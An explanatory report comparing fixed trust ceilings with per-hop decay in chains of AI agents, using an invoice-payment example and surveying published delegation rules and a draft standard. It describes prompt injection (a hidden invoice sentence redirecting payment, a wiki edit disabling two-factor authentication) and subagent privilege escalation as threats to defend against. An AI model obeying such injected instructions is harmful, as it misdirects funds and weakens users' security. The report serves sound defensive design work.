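# Should trust shrink at every step in a chain of AI agents? Fixed ceilings compared with per-hop decay

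## The two rules, worked through on one chain of agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools, for example by reading files, querying databases, sending messages or paying bills. Agents can also hand work to other agents, which may hand parts of it on again, so a person's instruction can pass through several programs before an agent carries it out. The system's builder has to decide how freely the last agent should act on an instruction that no person gave it directly. One simple option is a ceiling rule, which lets each agent act as freely as the agent that called it, but no more freely. Another is a decay rule, which makes each agent act a little less freely than the one before, even when nothing has gone wrong.

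Suppose a finance manager asks an agent to close the month's accounts. That agent is an orchestrator, which splits up a job and assigns the parts. It calls a planner to put the steps in order. The planner calls a reconciler to match the ledger against the bank statements. The reconciler finds eleven approved but unpaid supplier invoices and calls a fourth agent that can post payments. The posting agent receives a text instruction to pay all eleven today. The manager didn't write that instruction. The first three agents produced it while carrying out the request to close the accounts.

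A sequence like this is an *agent chain*. The manager is its *originating principal*, the person or organisation whose request started it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, uses "principals" for those whose instructions a model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. An agent that hands work on is a *caller*, and the agent that receives it is a *subagent*. Agents in the middle of a chain are both. The planner, for example, is the orchestrator's subagent and the reconciler's caller. Each handoff of instructions from a caller to a subagent is a *hop*. The accounts chain has three hops, because counting starts at the orchestrator, which heard from the manager directly.

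A conventional payment program would check whether the request came from an account with the right to pay, and then pay. The posting agent has to interpret the reconciler's message, which is all it has to go on. That message may be exactly what the manager would want. But the manager may have said to hold anything above $20,000, and the planner may have dropped the condition when it summarised the task. The share of an instruction's content that survives such restating is its *relay fidelity*. Or a fraudster may have hidden a sentence in one of the invoices ordering the reader to pay a new bank account, and the reconciler may have taken it for an instruction. Placing text where an agent will read it and mistake it for an instruction is *prompt injection*. It is one way to cause a *compromise*, in which an agent passes on instructions that an attacker or a malfunction has put in place of the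 real ones.

In each of these cases, the posting agent could receive a well-formed message from its proper caller. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the transitive delegation problem, in which the final action passes authentication but no longer reflects what the person authorised. Ignoring all relayed instructions would make delegation pointless. Under Claude's constitution, a Claude orchestrator acts as an operator (a business that deploys the model) or user to its subagents, so its instructions carry a principal's weight, while anything the subagents send back counts as information rather than instructions. This doesn't settle how much weight an instruction should keep as it is passed down the chain.

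### Permissions and latitude

Permissions and latitude both limit what the posting agent does. Its *permissions* are the tools, data and actions that software lets it use. For example, it can read approved invoices and pay suppliers already on file. Its *latitude* is how far it will act on an instruction, within those permissions, without asking first. With much latitude, it pays all eleven invoices immediately. With less, it pays the small ones and asks about the rest, and with very little, it asks before paying anything. *Agent-ZTA* (2026), a proposed security model for agent chains, makes a similar distinction between the limit of the authority an agent is delegated and the part of that authority it can use at the moment.

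Permissions determine which actions are open to an agent, and latitude governs how it chooses among them. The design in *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) keeps natural language out of permissions entirely. It treats every message from a subagent as data, and software outside the models works out from a signed record what each agent may do. Muruaga says the design does not try to stop a compromised agent from choosing badly among the actions open to it. Paying a real supplier twice could be such a choice.

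Sets of permissions also can't always be ranked as numbers can, and there is no inherent way to take 90 per cent of one. One set is narrower than another if the larger contains it, but often neither contains the other, as with "read the ledger" and "post payments". Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, treat permission to read one customer's file as narrower than permission to read all support records, but they leave each deployment to define how its scopes compare. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, likewise say that each domain must supply the ordering.

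Per-hop decay multiplies latitude at each step, so latitude has to be a number. Here it runs from 0, where the instruction has no effect on what the agent does, to 1, where the agent acts as if the originating principal had given it the instruction directly. This is a simplification, because an agent's readiness to act depends on the action, and nobody can measure it as a single number.

### The formulas

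Write L(n) for latitude after n hops, so that L(0) belongs to the orchestrator. The *ceiling rule* is

L(n+1) ≤ L(n).

A caller may pass on everything it holds, or less. If every caller passes on everything, the two sides are equal at every hop and the last agent holds L(0), however long the chain is.

The *decay rule* is

L(n+1) = d × L(n),

where d, the *decay factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. After one hop latitude is d × L(0), after two it is d × d × L(0), and in general

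L(n) = L(0) × dⁿ.

Taking off a fixed amount at each hop would also be decay, but the proportional form is easier to work with and never falls below zero. The formula gives the most a subagent may hold, and a caller can still hand over less. With L(0) = 1 and d = 0.9, and no caller giving less than it may, the accounts chain looks like this:

| Agent | Hops | Latitude under the ceiling rule | Latitude under the decay rule |
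|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Planner | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Reconciler | 2 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Posting agent | 3 | 1 | 0.729 |

If the posting agent called another agent to deal with the bank, that agent's trust would be 1 under the ceiling rule and about 0.656 under decay.

These figures matter only once they decide something. An *action threshold* is the least latitude, or the least confidence that an instruction is authentic, at which an agent may take a given action. Companies already want something of the kind. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* imagines an agent that finds a company overspending on software subscriptions, and supposes that the company would want a person to approve before the agent cancels any. Say the finance department sets a threshold of 0.8 for posting payments. Under the ceiling rule the posting agent pays the invoices.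 Under decay it holds 0.729, so it stops and asks, although every agent did its work properly and every message was faithful. (The decay factor and the threshold together fix how many hops a chain can run before this happens.)

Latitude can also be graduated. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes "graduated authority", in which agents with little trust face caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while agents with strong reputations work with little interference. If the finance department capped payments at $50,000 for an agent with full latitude and scaled the cap in proportion, the posting agent's cap under decay would be $36,450.

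### What a decay rule charges for

Decay is different from ordinary caution about a doubtful link. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Core Concepts*, a guide to calculating trust along chains, gives an example in which A trusts B at 0.8 and B trusts C at 0.7. To calculate how much A should trust C, one can take the minimum, which gives 0.7, or multiply the two values, which gives 0.56. Another option is to multiply and then discount the result further for the length of the path.

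Taking the minimum is equivalent to the ceiling rule. Plain multiplication lowers the result only when someone had a reason to doubt B or C, since the product is 1 if both links are 1. The length discount lowers the result even when every link is perfect, and the decay column in the table shows that discount alone. So a builder can reduce latitude when a particular agent looks unreliable without using a decay rule, which is needed only if the builder thinks the hop itself is a reason to reduce it.

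Earlier research on trust networks, which studies whose word to rely on, also uses discounts of this sort. *CAT* (2025), which presents a machine-learning model for predicting trust between members of a network, cites earlier findings that trust passes along only under certain conditions and tends to decay with distance. Its model performed best when it used only immediate neighbours.

*NostrAgent* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents that publish endorsements of one another's skills. To score a stranger, the system multiplies the confidence ratings along each path of endorsements, then multiplies by 0.5 for every link. It ignores paths longer than four links. It combines the remaining paths by subtracting each path's score from 1, multiplying the results together, and subtracting that product from 1. A single path of two fully confident endorsements scores 0.25. Two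 separate paths of that kind have a combined score of 1 − 0.75², or about 0.44.

With a decay factor of 0.5, the posting agent's score in the accounts chain would fall to 0.125. But Larsen and Moghaddam use the score to choose between competing services, such as two suppliers of weather data, not to decide how far an agent should obey its caller. A distant but well-regarded service can gather endorsements along many paths, each offsetting some of the decay, whereas an instruction usually arrives along a single path and takes the full discount.

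### Narrowing by choice, decay and depth limits

Writers on agent security use "attenuation" for several different restrictions, and often describe them as stricter than their formulas are. The five examples here are all ceiling rules, which let an agent have as much authority or trust as its caller but no more. Larsen and Moghaddam define attenuation as the requirement that each handoff narrows authority, but their software checks only that a subagent's capabilities are a subset of its caller's, which allows the two sets to be equal. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) concludes from the same kind of formula that authority "can only decrease along a delegation chain". Muruaga computes an agent's scope as the overlap between its caller's scope and its own role, and describes the result as always narrower, but the overlap is the caller's entire scope whenever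 the role covers it. Microsoft's *ADR 0016* (2026), a design record for the agent software AgentMesh, uses a trust score from 0 to 1,000. A child agent gets the lower of its parent's ceiling and the ceiling requested for it, so a parent at 300 can have a child at 300. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) words the requirement more exactly, asking that authority at each hop be "no wider than at the hop before".

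Under a ceiling, a sensible caller *narrows by choice*. The reconciler needs the bank statements but the posting agent does not, so the reconciler passes on only the right to pay eleven named invoices. How much to hold back depends on the task, and it may be nearly everything at one hop and nothing at the next. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) deals with data that one organisation shares with another's agents. There, the data's owner sets the ceiling, including the fields, actions, purpose and number of hops, and the holder narrows beneath it, because only the holder knows how its own work will be divided. Both the ceiling rule and the decay rule allow this narrowing without requiring it.

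If permissions can only pass down the chain, the planner and the reconciler must both hold the right to pay, which neither needs, so that the posting agent can receive it. To avoid this, Sharma and Shah propose that an agent needing more permissions than its caller holds should get a new grant from an independent authority.

Under a decay rule, latitude falls at every hop, whether or not the task calls for it. A rule about sets of capabilities can work similarly. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, requires a subagent's capabilities to be a strict subset of its caller's, so each hop removes at least one, and an agent with a single capability has nothing it can delegate. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a permission system for agent workflows, appears to have the same requirement but works as a fixed ceiling with a limit on depth. Each grant must shrink in at least one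 respect out of purpose, data labels, operations, destinations and remaining depth. Remaining depth has to fall at every hop anyway, which satisfies the rule, so a subagent can keep everything else its caller had.

The countdown is a *depth limit*, a maximum number of hops after which no agent may delegate further. Ibrahim and Li list it separately from restrictions of scope and write it as a number K. At K = 0 an agent may not delegate onward, and at K = 1 one hop is allowed. A depth limit is decay in a single step, with latitude L(n) staying at L(0) for every hop up to K and dropping to 0 beyond it. With a limit of three, the accounts chain runs as it would under a plain ceiling. With a limit of two, the reconciler still works at full latitude, but it cannot call the posting agent, and the invoices wait for a person. Like per-hop decay, the limit depends on the number of hops, whatever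 the task, but it leaves every instruction inside the limit at full strength.

### The case for decay, and its price

Three arguments support reducing latitude at every hop. First, as Muruaga observes, each hop adds a point at which authority may be compromised, so the longer the chain, the more likely it is that somebody has tampered with the instruction. Second, paraphrasing loses meaning. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calculates that if each hop preserves the principal's intent with probability 0.97, about 14 per cent of that intent is gone after five hops. Third, responsibility becomes harder to assign. If four agents contributed to an action and none of them logged the chain, the action is, as O'Reilly's *Who Authorized That* puts it, traceable to a system "but not to a decision".

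The main drawback of decay is that it reduces trust just as much in chains where nothing has gone wrong, so a long, legitimate pipeline can have too little trust left by the time it reaches the step it was built to perform.

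## What developers' published rules and agent software require

Three large AI developers have published rules for delegation, and these rules all come closer to a ceiling than to decay. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a similar document for the models behind ChatGPT, describe how a model should treat the instructions it gets, so they mainly concern latitude. Microsoft's design record for AgentMesh limits what software will let an agent do, so it mainly concerns permissions, as does a proposed internet standard for agent chains. None of these rules reduces trust by a fixed share at every hop. The proposed standard caps the number of hops, while one of OpenAI's tools for running teams of agents has no fixed cap.

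### How a model should treat its caller's instructions

Anthropic ranks Claude's principals by role, with Anthropic first, then operators, then users, though the order isn't strict. By default users get "a bit less latitude than operators". Roles depend on position in the conversation, so a person, a company or another copy of Claude can be an operator, and a Claude orchestrator can be its subagents' operator or user. The number of agents a message has passed through doesn't affect the ranking. In the accounts chain, the posting agent would treat the reconciler's message just as the planner treated the orchestrator's.

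The constitution also sets a ceiling for operators, who can let users change Claude's behaviour in ways that "equal but don't exceed" what the operators may do themselves. Applying this ceiling to subagents is an inference. If the orchestrator counts as the planner's operator, and the planner as the reconciler's, each might pass on all the permissions it holds, but no more.

The roles alone don't guarantee that result. Suppose the finance manager is using an accounting product that a software company built on Claude. The company is the operator and the manager is a user, so the orchestrator gives the manager's requests user-level trust. The orchestrator then writes instructions for the planner, perhaps in the system prompt, the opening text where operators usually put theirs. The orchestrator is the operator in the planner's conversation, so by default the planner would allow it slightly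 more latitude than the orchestrator allowed the manager. To prevent this, each agent would need to know how much trust its caller had received and treat that as a limit.

Anthropic's advice on unverified claims may matter more in a long chain. When a user's message includes unverified text that purports to come from the operator, Claude should be wary of giving that text more than user-level trust. It can be less wary of a request for more caution, because it would accept that from the user anyway. The same reasoning would distinguish between two messages that the reconciler might send to the posting agent. The posting agent could safely act on "the manager wants anything above $20,000 held" without checking, but not on "the manager has approved the payments above $20,000". A decay factor applied to every instruction would discount both equally, although only the second could lead to a wrong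 payment.

*Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that the constitution "doesn't really consider inter-agent and inter-model communication". This is a little harsh, because the constitution does assign roles to orchestrators and subagents, but that passage is short and its example has only one hop. Anthropic acknowledges that roles can be ambiguous in systems with several models, asks Claude to use discernment there, and expects to publish more detailed guidance.

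OpenAI also ranks instructions by where they come from. *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls this ranking, the "chain of command", the core of the Model Spec. Rules that nobody can override come first, followed by instructions from OpenAI, then developers, then users. When an agent works on its own, OpenAI adds a "scope of autonomy", which the model and the user should both understand before the work begins. The scope covers the sub-goals the model may pursue, the side effects it may cause (such as spending money or reading data), and the points at which it must stop and ask.

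OpenAI requires a model that delegates to make sure its subagents, "and their sub-agents in turn", work under the same scope. Suppose the finance manager agrees that the orchestrator may pay approved invoices of up to $20,000 each, must ask about larger ones, and must finish by six o'clock. The posting agent, three hops away, works under the same limits, so it can pay a $15,000 invoice without asking, just as the orchestrator can. In the report's notation, L(3) = L(0). Read literally, "the same scope" would also forbid a caller from giving a subagent less authority than it holds itself. OpenAI probably does not intend this, since it also wants scopes to keep breadth and access to a minimum.

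Only the original user or developer can widen the scope. If the posting agent meets a $30,000 invoice, neither the reconciler nor the orchestrator can approve it, so the question has to go back to a person. Every subagent must respect later changes to the scope, including requests to stop work, so any narrowing has to be passed down the whole chain. Each scope also needs a timer that expires at the same time however many agents are in the chain. When it expires, the agents stop until someone confirms a new scope.

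OpenAI is more cautious about whether to delegate. The *Model Spec* lists "spawning sub-agents" among high-risk activities, alongside hacking and deception, and prohibits them all unless applicable instructions explicitly authorise them. It also counts delegation as a side effect that a model should minimise, since a subagent may cause further side effects. A long chain therefore needs authorisation, but once it is authorised, these rules don't restrict later agents more than earlier ones.

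These provisions come from the edition of 27 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company introduced its principles for agents in September 2025 and revised the document again in December 2025 and August 2026. The notes on those two revisions cover teenagers, false premises and candour about what a model can do. They mention no change to the rule on subagents, but both revisions included small edits that the notes don't list.

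### Ceilings built into software

Microsoft adopted its ceiling in May 2026 to close a loophole. AgentMesh uses trust scores to decide which capabilities an agent can use. A new subagent used to start at 500, whatever its caller's score, and could climb to 1,000 with good behaviour. A caller with a score of 300 could therefore create a subagent more trusted than itself and use it to do work the caller could not do directly, which security engineers call privilege escalation.

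Under the new rule, the caller's current score becomes a hard limit on the subagent's. The subagent starts at the default of 500 or at the limit, whichever is lower. If the orchestrator in the accounts chain has a score of 300, the planner, the reconciler and the posting agent each start at 300 and cannot rise above it. A decay factor of 0.9 would instead give them 270, 243 and about 219.

If the orchestrator has a score of 800, the planner starts at 500 and can earn up to 800. Microsoft's wording is less clear about what happens if the planner calls the reconciler while its own score is still 500. One sentence sets the limit at the caller's current score, which would hold the reconciler to 500. The formula for longer chains uses the caller's ceiling, which is 800. The reconciler could then end up more trusted than the planner, which is the fault Microsoft set out to correct. The record's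 summary states that a subagent's trust never exceeds its caller's "at delegation time", so 500 is the better reading.

That phrase also leaves a gap when the calling agent's score falls later. Suppose the planner has a score of 700 when it calls the reconciler, then misbehaves and drops to 300. The reconciler's limit was correct when AgentMesh set it, but the record describes no step for lowering it afterwards. Evidence of misbehavior would therefore lower the planner's score, but not necessarily the limits of agents already working for it.

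Microsoft acknowledges that in a trusted environment, its rule may leave a subagent "artificially constrained" just because its caller has a low score. The company considers this better than leaving subagents unbounded, and it lets operators raise the caller's score or set ceilings themselves. Decay draws a similar complaint, since it also lowers trust in a sound agent because of its place in a chain. But under Microsoft's rule this happens only if some agent further up has a low score. If every agent in a chain of ten has earned 900, the chain can keep that score to the end, while a decay factor of 0.9 would leave the agent at the tenth hop with about 314.

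AgentMesh already expressed trust as a number, so Microsoft could have added decay with one more multiplication. But the record doesn't show that its engineers considered decay and rejected it, since the only alternative in the record is to leave subagents with no bound.

*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026), a proposed internet standard, deals with permissions that can't be reduced to one score. Asor submitted it in August to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. It is an individual's draft, still in progress, and expires in February 2027 unless someone renews or replaces it.

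Asor starts from a weakness in OAuth, a widely used family of standards for letting one program act on another's behalf. An existing OAuth extension can record every earlier agent in a chain, but the service receiving the request checks only the current one. The entries for earlier agents are there for auditors. A payment service could receive the record of the whole accounts chain and still not check whether the posting agent had more authority than the reconciler.

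In Asor's design, each agent carries a signed token listing the actions it may take, where it may take them, and any numerical limits. When an agent delegates, its subagent gets the overlap between the permissions requested and those the delegating agent holds. Each new token also contains a digital fingerprint of the delegating agent's token, so nobody can pass it off as derived from a broader one. Before carrying out an action, the service checks the signatures and fingerprints back to a trusted source and confirms that each token grants no more than the one before it. If any check fails, the service refuses the action. It can do all this without contacting a central server.

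Suppose the orchestrator's token allows payments of up to $50,000. If the planner requests a $50,000 limit, it gets the full amount. If the reconciler then requests $80,000, it still gets $50,000. If the posting agent needs only $20,000, it can request that lower limit. So this form of attenuation is also a ceiling, and a subagent's limit can equal its caller's. Likewise, a subagent's token can expire at the same time as its caller's, but not later.

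Asor's design partly addresses the worry that agents lose conditions when they reword instructions. A limit in the caller's token must also appear in the subagent's, because Asor treats a missing limit as no limit, and the check fails. If the manager's $20,000 limit is in the first token, the planner can't drop it while summarising the task, but the tokens offer no protection if the manager only mentioned the limit in conversation. A condition that can be written as a precise limit therefore doesn't need a per-hop discount to survive the chain, so the argument from paraphrase applies only to the rest of what the manager meant.

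Asor also points out that prompt injection can't make a subagent use authority that its caller lacked. In the accounts chain, if the tokens allowed payments only to suppliers on file, the payment service would reject a transfer to a fraudster's account but accept an inflated payment to a genuine supplier, as long as the amount was within the limit.

### Depth limits and inherited tools

Asor combines the ceiling with a depth limit. The first token sets the maximum length of the chain, and no later agent can raise it. The draft suggests a low number such as 5, which allows five tokens, including the orchestrator's, and therefore four hops. The accounts chain would fit, with room for one more agent to deal with the bank, but the next handoff would fail even if the task were harmless.

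Asor offers the number as an example and gives no calculation for it. The limit is there to stop chains from growing without bound, and the format has no matching limit on how many subagents one caller can have, which Asor leaves to the system that issues the tokens. (Alan Karp, who works on capability-based security, argues against depth limits.)

OpenAI has taken the opposite approach in its Responses API, an interface through which other companies' programs use its models. A main agent can create subagents, which can create more. According to the documentation, OpenAI sets no fixed limit on the depth of the resulting tree or the total number of subagents. It does provide a setting that limits how many can be active at once, with a default of three across the whole tree. The company recommends the default for most workloads but doesn't present it as a safety measure.

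Every agent in the tree also has access to all the tools in the original request. If a developer built the accounts chain this way and included a tool for posting payments, both the planner and the posting agent could use it. A caller could tell its subagent not to use the tool, but could not remove it. At least for permissions, this is the ceiling rule without the option to give a subagent less access than its caller.

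A developer could add stricter rules. When an agent calls one of the developer's own functions, the call runs only if the developer's program carries it out, so the program can reject it. OpenAI names each subagent by its position, so "/root/reviewer/tester" is two hops from the main agent. A program could count the steps in the name and set a depth limit, such as rejecting payment requests from beyond the second hop, or apply decay, such as multiplying a spending cap by 0.9 for each step.

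The same goes for the authorisation that the *Model Spec* requires before a model creates subagents. A developer has to switch the feature on, and can then add a message telling the main agent when to use it. One of OpenAI's sample messages forbids subagents unless the user explicitly asks for them, while another encourages the model to use them whenever parallel work would materially improve speed or quality.

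Subagents inherit slightly less in a second OpenAI product, the Agents API. They share the main agent's files and inherit the tools the developer has connected through the Model Context Protocol (a common standard for linking models to outside services), along with the credentials for those tools and any restrictions on their use. But they can't use function tools, which the developer's own program runs. If the finance department made payment posting a function tool, only the main agent could use it, so the posting agent would have to report back and let the main agent pay. This amounts to a depth limit of zero for function tools. OpenAI gives no reason for the restriction, which may be technical.

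The table compares the rules. The entry for Anthropic's ceiling rests on the inference described above.

| Rule | What it governs | What a subagent may have | Limit on hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, constitution | Latitude | By inference, as much as its caller | None in the passage on subagents |
| OpenAI, *Model Spec* | Latitude and permissions | The same scope as its caller | None in the rule on subagents |
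| OpenAI, Responses API | Permissions | Every tool in the request | No fixed limit |
| OpenAI, Agents API | Permissions | Connected tools and credentials, but no function tools | Not stated |
| Microsoft, AgentMesh | A trust score that controls permissions | Up to its caller's score at the time | None |
| Asor, draft standard | Permissions | Up to everything its caller holds | Yes, with 5 tokens as an example |

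### The problem that ceilings solve

NostrAgent and AgentKernel do penalize every hop, but neither governs how far an agent should act on its caller's instructions. The larger developers' stated reasons for preferring ceilings mostly concern a different danger from the one decay addresses, so their preference isn't a verdict against decay. Microsoft wanted to stop agents from gaining trust by delegating. Asor wants a service to be able to prove that no agent has more authority than its caller. OpenAI wants to spare users harmful misunderstandings and surprises, so it holds every agent to what the user agreed. Anthropic bases its ranking of principals on each one's role, responsibility and accountability. A ceiling fully addresses Microsoft's and Asor's concerns, because agents that can't exceed their caller's authority can't gain any by delegating, however long the chain gets.

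The arguments for decay concern an instruction that stays within everyone's authority but no longer matches what the originating principal asked for. Comparing one agent's authority with another's won't reveal this change.

OpenAI addresses this danger without counting hops. Under its *Model Spec*, if the source of an instruction is unclear, or the instruction seems at odds with what the user wants, the model should ask the user before doing anything potentially harmful. In one example, a user tells the model to follow the security procedures on a company wiki, but an attacker has added directions to switch off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The model should notice that these directions depart from normal practice and check with the user before making any changes.

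In the accounts chain, this would mean that the posting agent questions a payment to an unfamiliar bank account but pays eleven ordinary invoices without querying them, whether it is three hops from the manager or thirteen. That avoids the main drawback of decay, but it depends on the bad instruction looking wrong to the agent that receives it. The posting agent would see nothing wrong with an instruction to pay a real supplier a plausible amount on the wrong day, so a discount for distance might still help in such cases.

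There is little public evidence on how well agents follow these rules. OpenAI states that its production models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*. In March 2026 it released a set of compliance tests, but they cover only text interactions. OpenAI uses separate internal tests for agentic settings and plans to extend the public tests to those settings. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution, and promises to report the differences in the documents it publishes with each model.

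A software limit doesn't depend on a model's cooperation, so it is easier to test. Asor's draft comes with sample chains that a correct program must accept and others it must reject, including chains with widened permissions, too many hops or a substituted caller. A program that passes has implemented the ceiling and the depth limit correctly. The tests don't measure how often the person's instructions reach the end of a permitted chain unchanged.

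## Calculating how risk grows and how soon decay stops a chain

A ceiling limits what an agent may do with an instruction, but it doesn't make the instruction more likely to be genuine. The compounding argument for decay is that each extra hop makes tampering more likely. Fairly simple arithmetic shows how quickly this risk grows, how much of it is worth accepting for a given action, and how many hops a decay rule allows before it stops the chain.

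### How compromise compounds

Suppose that at every hop there is the same probability, p, that the agent handing on the instruction is compromised. Suppose also that one agent's compromise has no bearing on another's, and that no later agent repairs a bad instruction. An instruction then survives one hop with probability 1 − p, and two hops with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). After n hops, the probability that it is still authentic, meaning that no agent has replaced it on the way, is

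q = (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Hops | Authentic if p = 0.01 | Authentic if p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| 5 | 95.1% | 77.4% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 59.9% |
| 20 | 81.8% | 35.8% |

In the three-hop accounts chain, the posting agent would receive an authentic instruction 97.0 per cent of the time at the lower rate and 85.7 per cent at the higher one. A designer can't work out p from a system's plans and has to get it from experiments with hostile instructions.

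The same formula also applies to honest mistakes. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, considers three agents in a row that are each right 85 per cent of the time. Their final answer is right only about 61 per cent of the time, although none of them reports a problem.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses the formula to estimate how much intent is lost. With a 3 per cent loss at each hop, the total loss after k hops is 1 − 0.97ᵏ, which is 14.1 per cent after five hops and 26.3 per cent after ten. The book counts the person's message to the first agent as a hop. If counting starts at the orchestrator, a five-agent chain has four hops and loses 11.5 per cent. The 3 per cent is an assumption, and only experiments can show how much meaning agents lose when they paraphrase.

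The book also treats a probability as if it were a share. With a 14 per cent chance that the whole instruction is wrong, most chains work perfectly, whereas if 14 per cent of its details are certain to be missing, every chain loses something. The result then depends on whether the missing detail was "hold anything above $20,000" or the name of a spreadsheet.

According to the book, intent gets lost for three reasons: a caller can't write down everything it wants, its subagent relies on sources the caller never sees, and the caller sees results but not the reasoning behind them. These problems recur at every hop, yet the book's remedy is a ceiling, which keeps the loss at any hop within the scope granted at the first. This limits the size of the damage but leaves its probability at 14.1 per cent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes narrowing at each hop as an intuition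 shared by a few early sources rather than a settled consensus, so the basis for even this remedy is still thin.

### How much doubt an action can bear

A 90 per cent chance that an instruction is authentic is ample for some actions and far too low for others. Let B be the benefit of acting on a true instruction and H the harm of acting on a false one, both compared with doing nothing. The expected gain from acting is

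q × B − (1 − q) × H,

which is positive only if

q > H/(H + B).

Suppose paying an invoice today earns a $500 discount, and paying a fraudster would cost $500. H equals B, so acting is worthwhile as long as q exceeds 0.5. With p = 0.01, that allows 68 hops. If a fraudulent payment would cost $4,500 instead, H is nine times B, the threshold rises to 0.9, and the limit drops to 10 hops. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to a single agent's work. If each step is 99 per cent reliable, the chance of a flawless run falls below half at step 69. The paper presents this only as a baseline, because agents can recover from errors and one error can make another more or less likely.

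One decay factor can't suit both payments if they share a latitude threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a factor of 0.935 correctly stops the riskier payment after 10 hops, but it also stops the safer one there, 58 hops too early. A factor of 0.99 lets the safer payment continue for its full 68 hops, but it lets the riskier one go just as far, and by then the instruction is almost as likely to be false as true.

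The builder can avoid this problem by giving each action its own threshold. With a decay factor of 0.99, the rule permits 68 hops for a payment with a threshold of 0.5 and 10 hops for one with a threshold of 0.9, because latitude now equals q. This is probably the most defensible form of decay, but it requires the builder to know p, and only the thresholds distinguish a risky payment from a safe one. *Intelligent AI Delegation* also treats trust as a threshold that depends on the task, so an agent with an excellent reputation may still fall short for a high-stakes task.

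So far the alternative to paying has been doing nothing, but the posting agent can usually ask the manager. Suppose a question costs C in time and delay, and the manager always answers correctly. Asking then avoids the whole expected harm, so the agent should pay without asking only if

(1 − q) × H < C.

If a question costs $50, the payment that risks $500 can go ahead without one for up to 10 hops rather than 68, and the payment that risks $4,500 for only one hop rather than 10. When questions cost little, a long chain therefore calls for more caution than the H/(H + B) threshold suggests, which is a point in favour of decay.

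*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* has a related formula for the share of an agent's actions that should go without human review. It compares the cost of a review with the expected harm of an unreviewed action, and includes a term for errors that feed into later actions. At the rate of spread the book assumes, about 78 per cent of actions should go unreviewed if the expected harm is 30 per cent of the cost of a review. The share falls to 8 per cent if the harm is 80 per cent of that cost, and a person should review everything if the harm exceeds the cost. The formula doesn't include the number of hops, though this could affect the expected harm. According to the book, nobody has estimated these quantities in a real deployment.

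### Ceilings reduce the harm, decay responds to the doubt

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) calculate an agent's expected harm by multiplying three factors: the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and its "blast radius", or how much it affects. They adapted the formula from the way banks estimate loan losses. A ceiling limits severity and blast radius, while decay responds to the probability.

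A ceiling can therefore make a long chain worth running. Suppose the finance department caps payments, which cuts the most a fraudster could take from $4,500 to $500 without blocking any useful payments. The threshold for q drops from 0.9 to 0.5, and the longest acceptable chain grows from 10 hops to 68. To get the same improvement by securing the agents, the builder would have to reduce p from 1 per cent to about 0.15 per cent.

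Decay makes the last agent stop, or ask, once an instruction has passed through enough agents to be doubtful. It doesn't make an agent harder to compromise. With graduated latitude it can also reduce the harm, because a payment cap that shrinks at each hop leaves less to steal. But the cap shrinks by a proportion the builder chose in advance, regardless of the size of the invoices.

Ceilings can't reduce H below what the task requires. If the task is to pay one genuine invoice for $200,000, the permission has to allow $200,000, and an attacker who changes the bank details could take all of it. For an action like that, the builder has to consider whether the instruction is authentic, either by checking it or by trusting it less the more hops it has passed through.

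### The reach of a decayed chain

If every caller passes on as much as the rule allows, an agent n hops away holds L(0) × dⁿ. It may act as long as that is at least the threshold, t. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n ≤ ln(t/L(0)) / ln d.

The inequality changes direction because ln d is negative. The longest permitted chain is the right-hand side rounded down to a whole number. The table shows this limit when the orchestrator starts with full latitude, L(0) = 1.

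| Action threshold | d = 0.9 | d = 0.95 | d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 hops | 13 hops | 68 hops |
| 0.8 | 2 hops | 4 hops | 22 hops |
| 0.9 | 1 hop | 2 hops | 10 hops |

The finance department's threshold of 0.8 allows two hops at a factor of 0.9, so the posting agent, at the third hop, had to stop. Chains that begin with less latitude end sooner. If the orchestrator starts at 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5, a factor of 0.9 allows four hops instead of six.

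*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for the number of steps a model can carry out before its success rate falls to a chosen level. It shows that once a model is already accurate, a small improvement at each step greatly lengthens the tasks it can finish. Small differences between decay factors likewise have large effects on how long a chain can run. A builder who has no measurements might pick 0.95 or 0.99 without much thought, but at a threshold of 0.5, a 20-hop pipeline can't finish with a factor of 0.95 and has 48 hops to spare with 0.99. The lowest factor that would let it finish is about 0.966 at that threshold and about 0.989 at a threshold of 0.8.

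If the builder overestimates the danger, most of the stops are false alarms. A decay factor of 0.9 matches the growth of risk when 10 per cent of agents are compromised. If the real figure is 1 per cent and the threshold is 0.5, decay allows six hops and stops the chain at the seventh, where 93 per cent of instructions are still authentic. The proper limit is 10 hops for the payment that risks $4,500 and 68 for the payment that risks $500, so decay allows four hops too few for the first and 62 too few for the second.

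### When agents fail together

The compounding formula treats the risk at each hop as independent, but many chains run on a single model. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a flaw in that model makes every agent misread the same invoice in the same way, and that there are no other risks. The final instruction then has a 95 per cent chance of being sound whether the chain has one hop or 20, because the shared risk applies only once. If each hop instead carried a separate 5 per cent risk, the chance after 20 hops would be 35.8 per cent.

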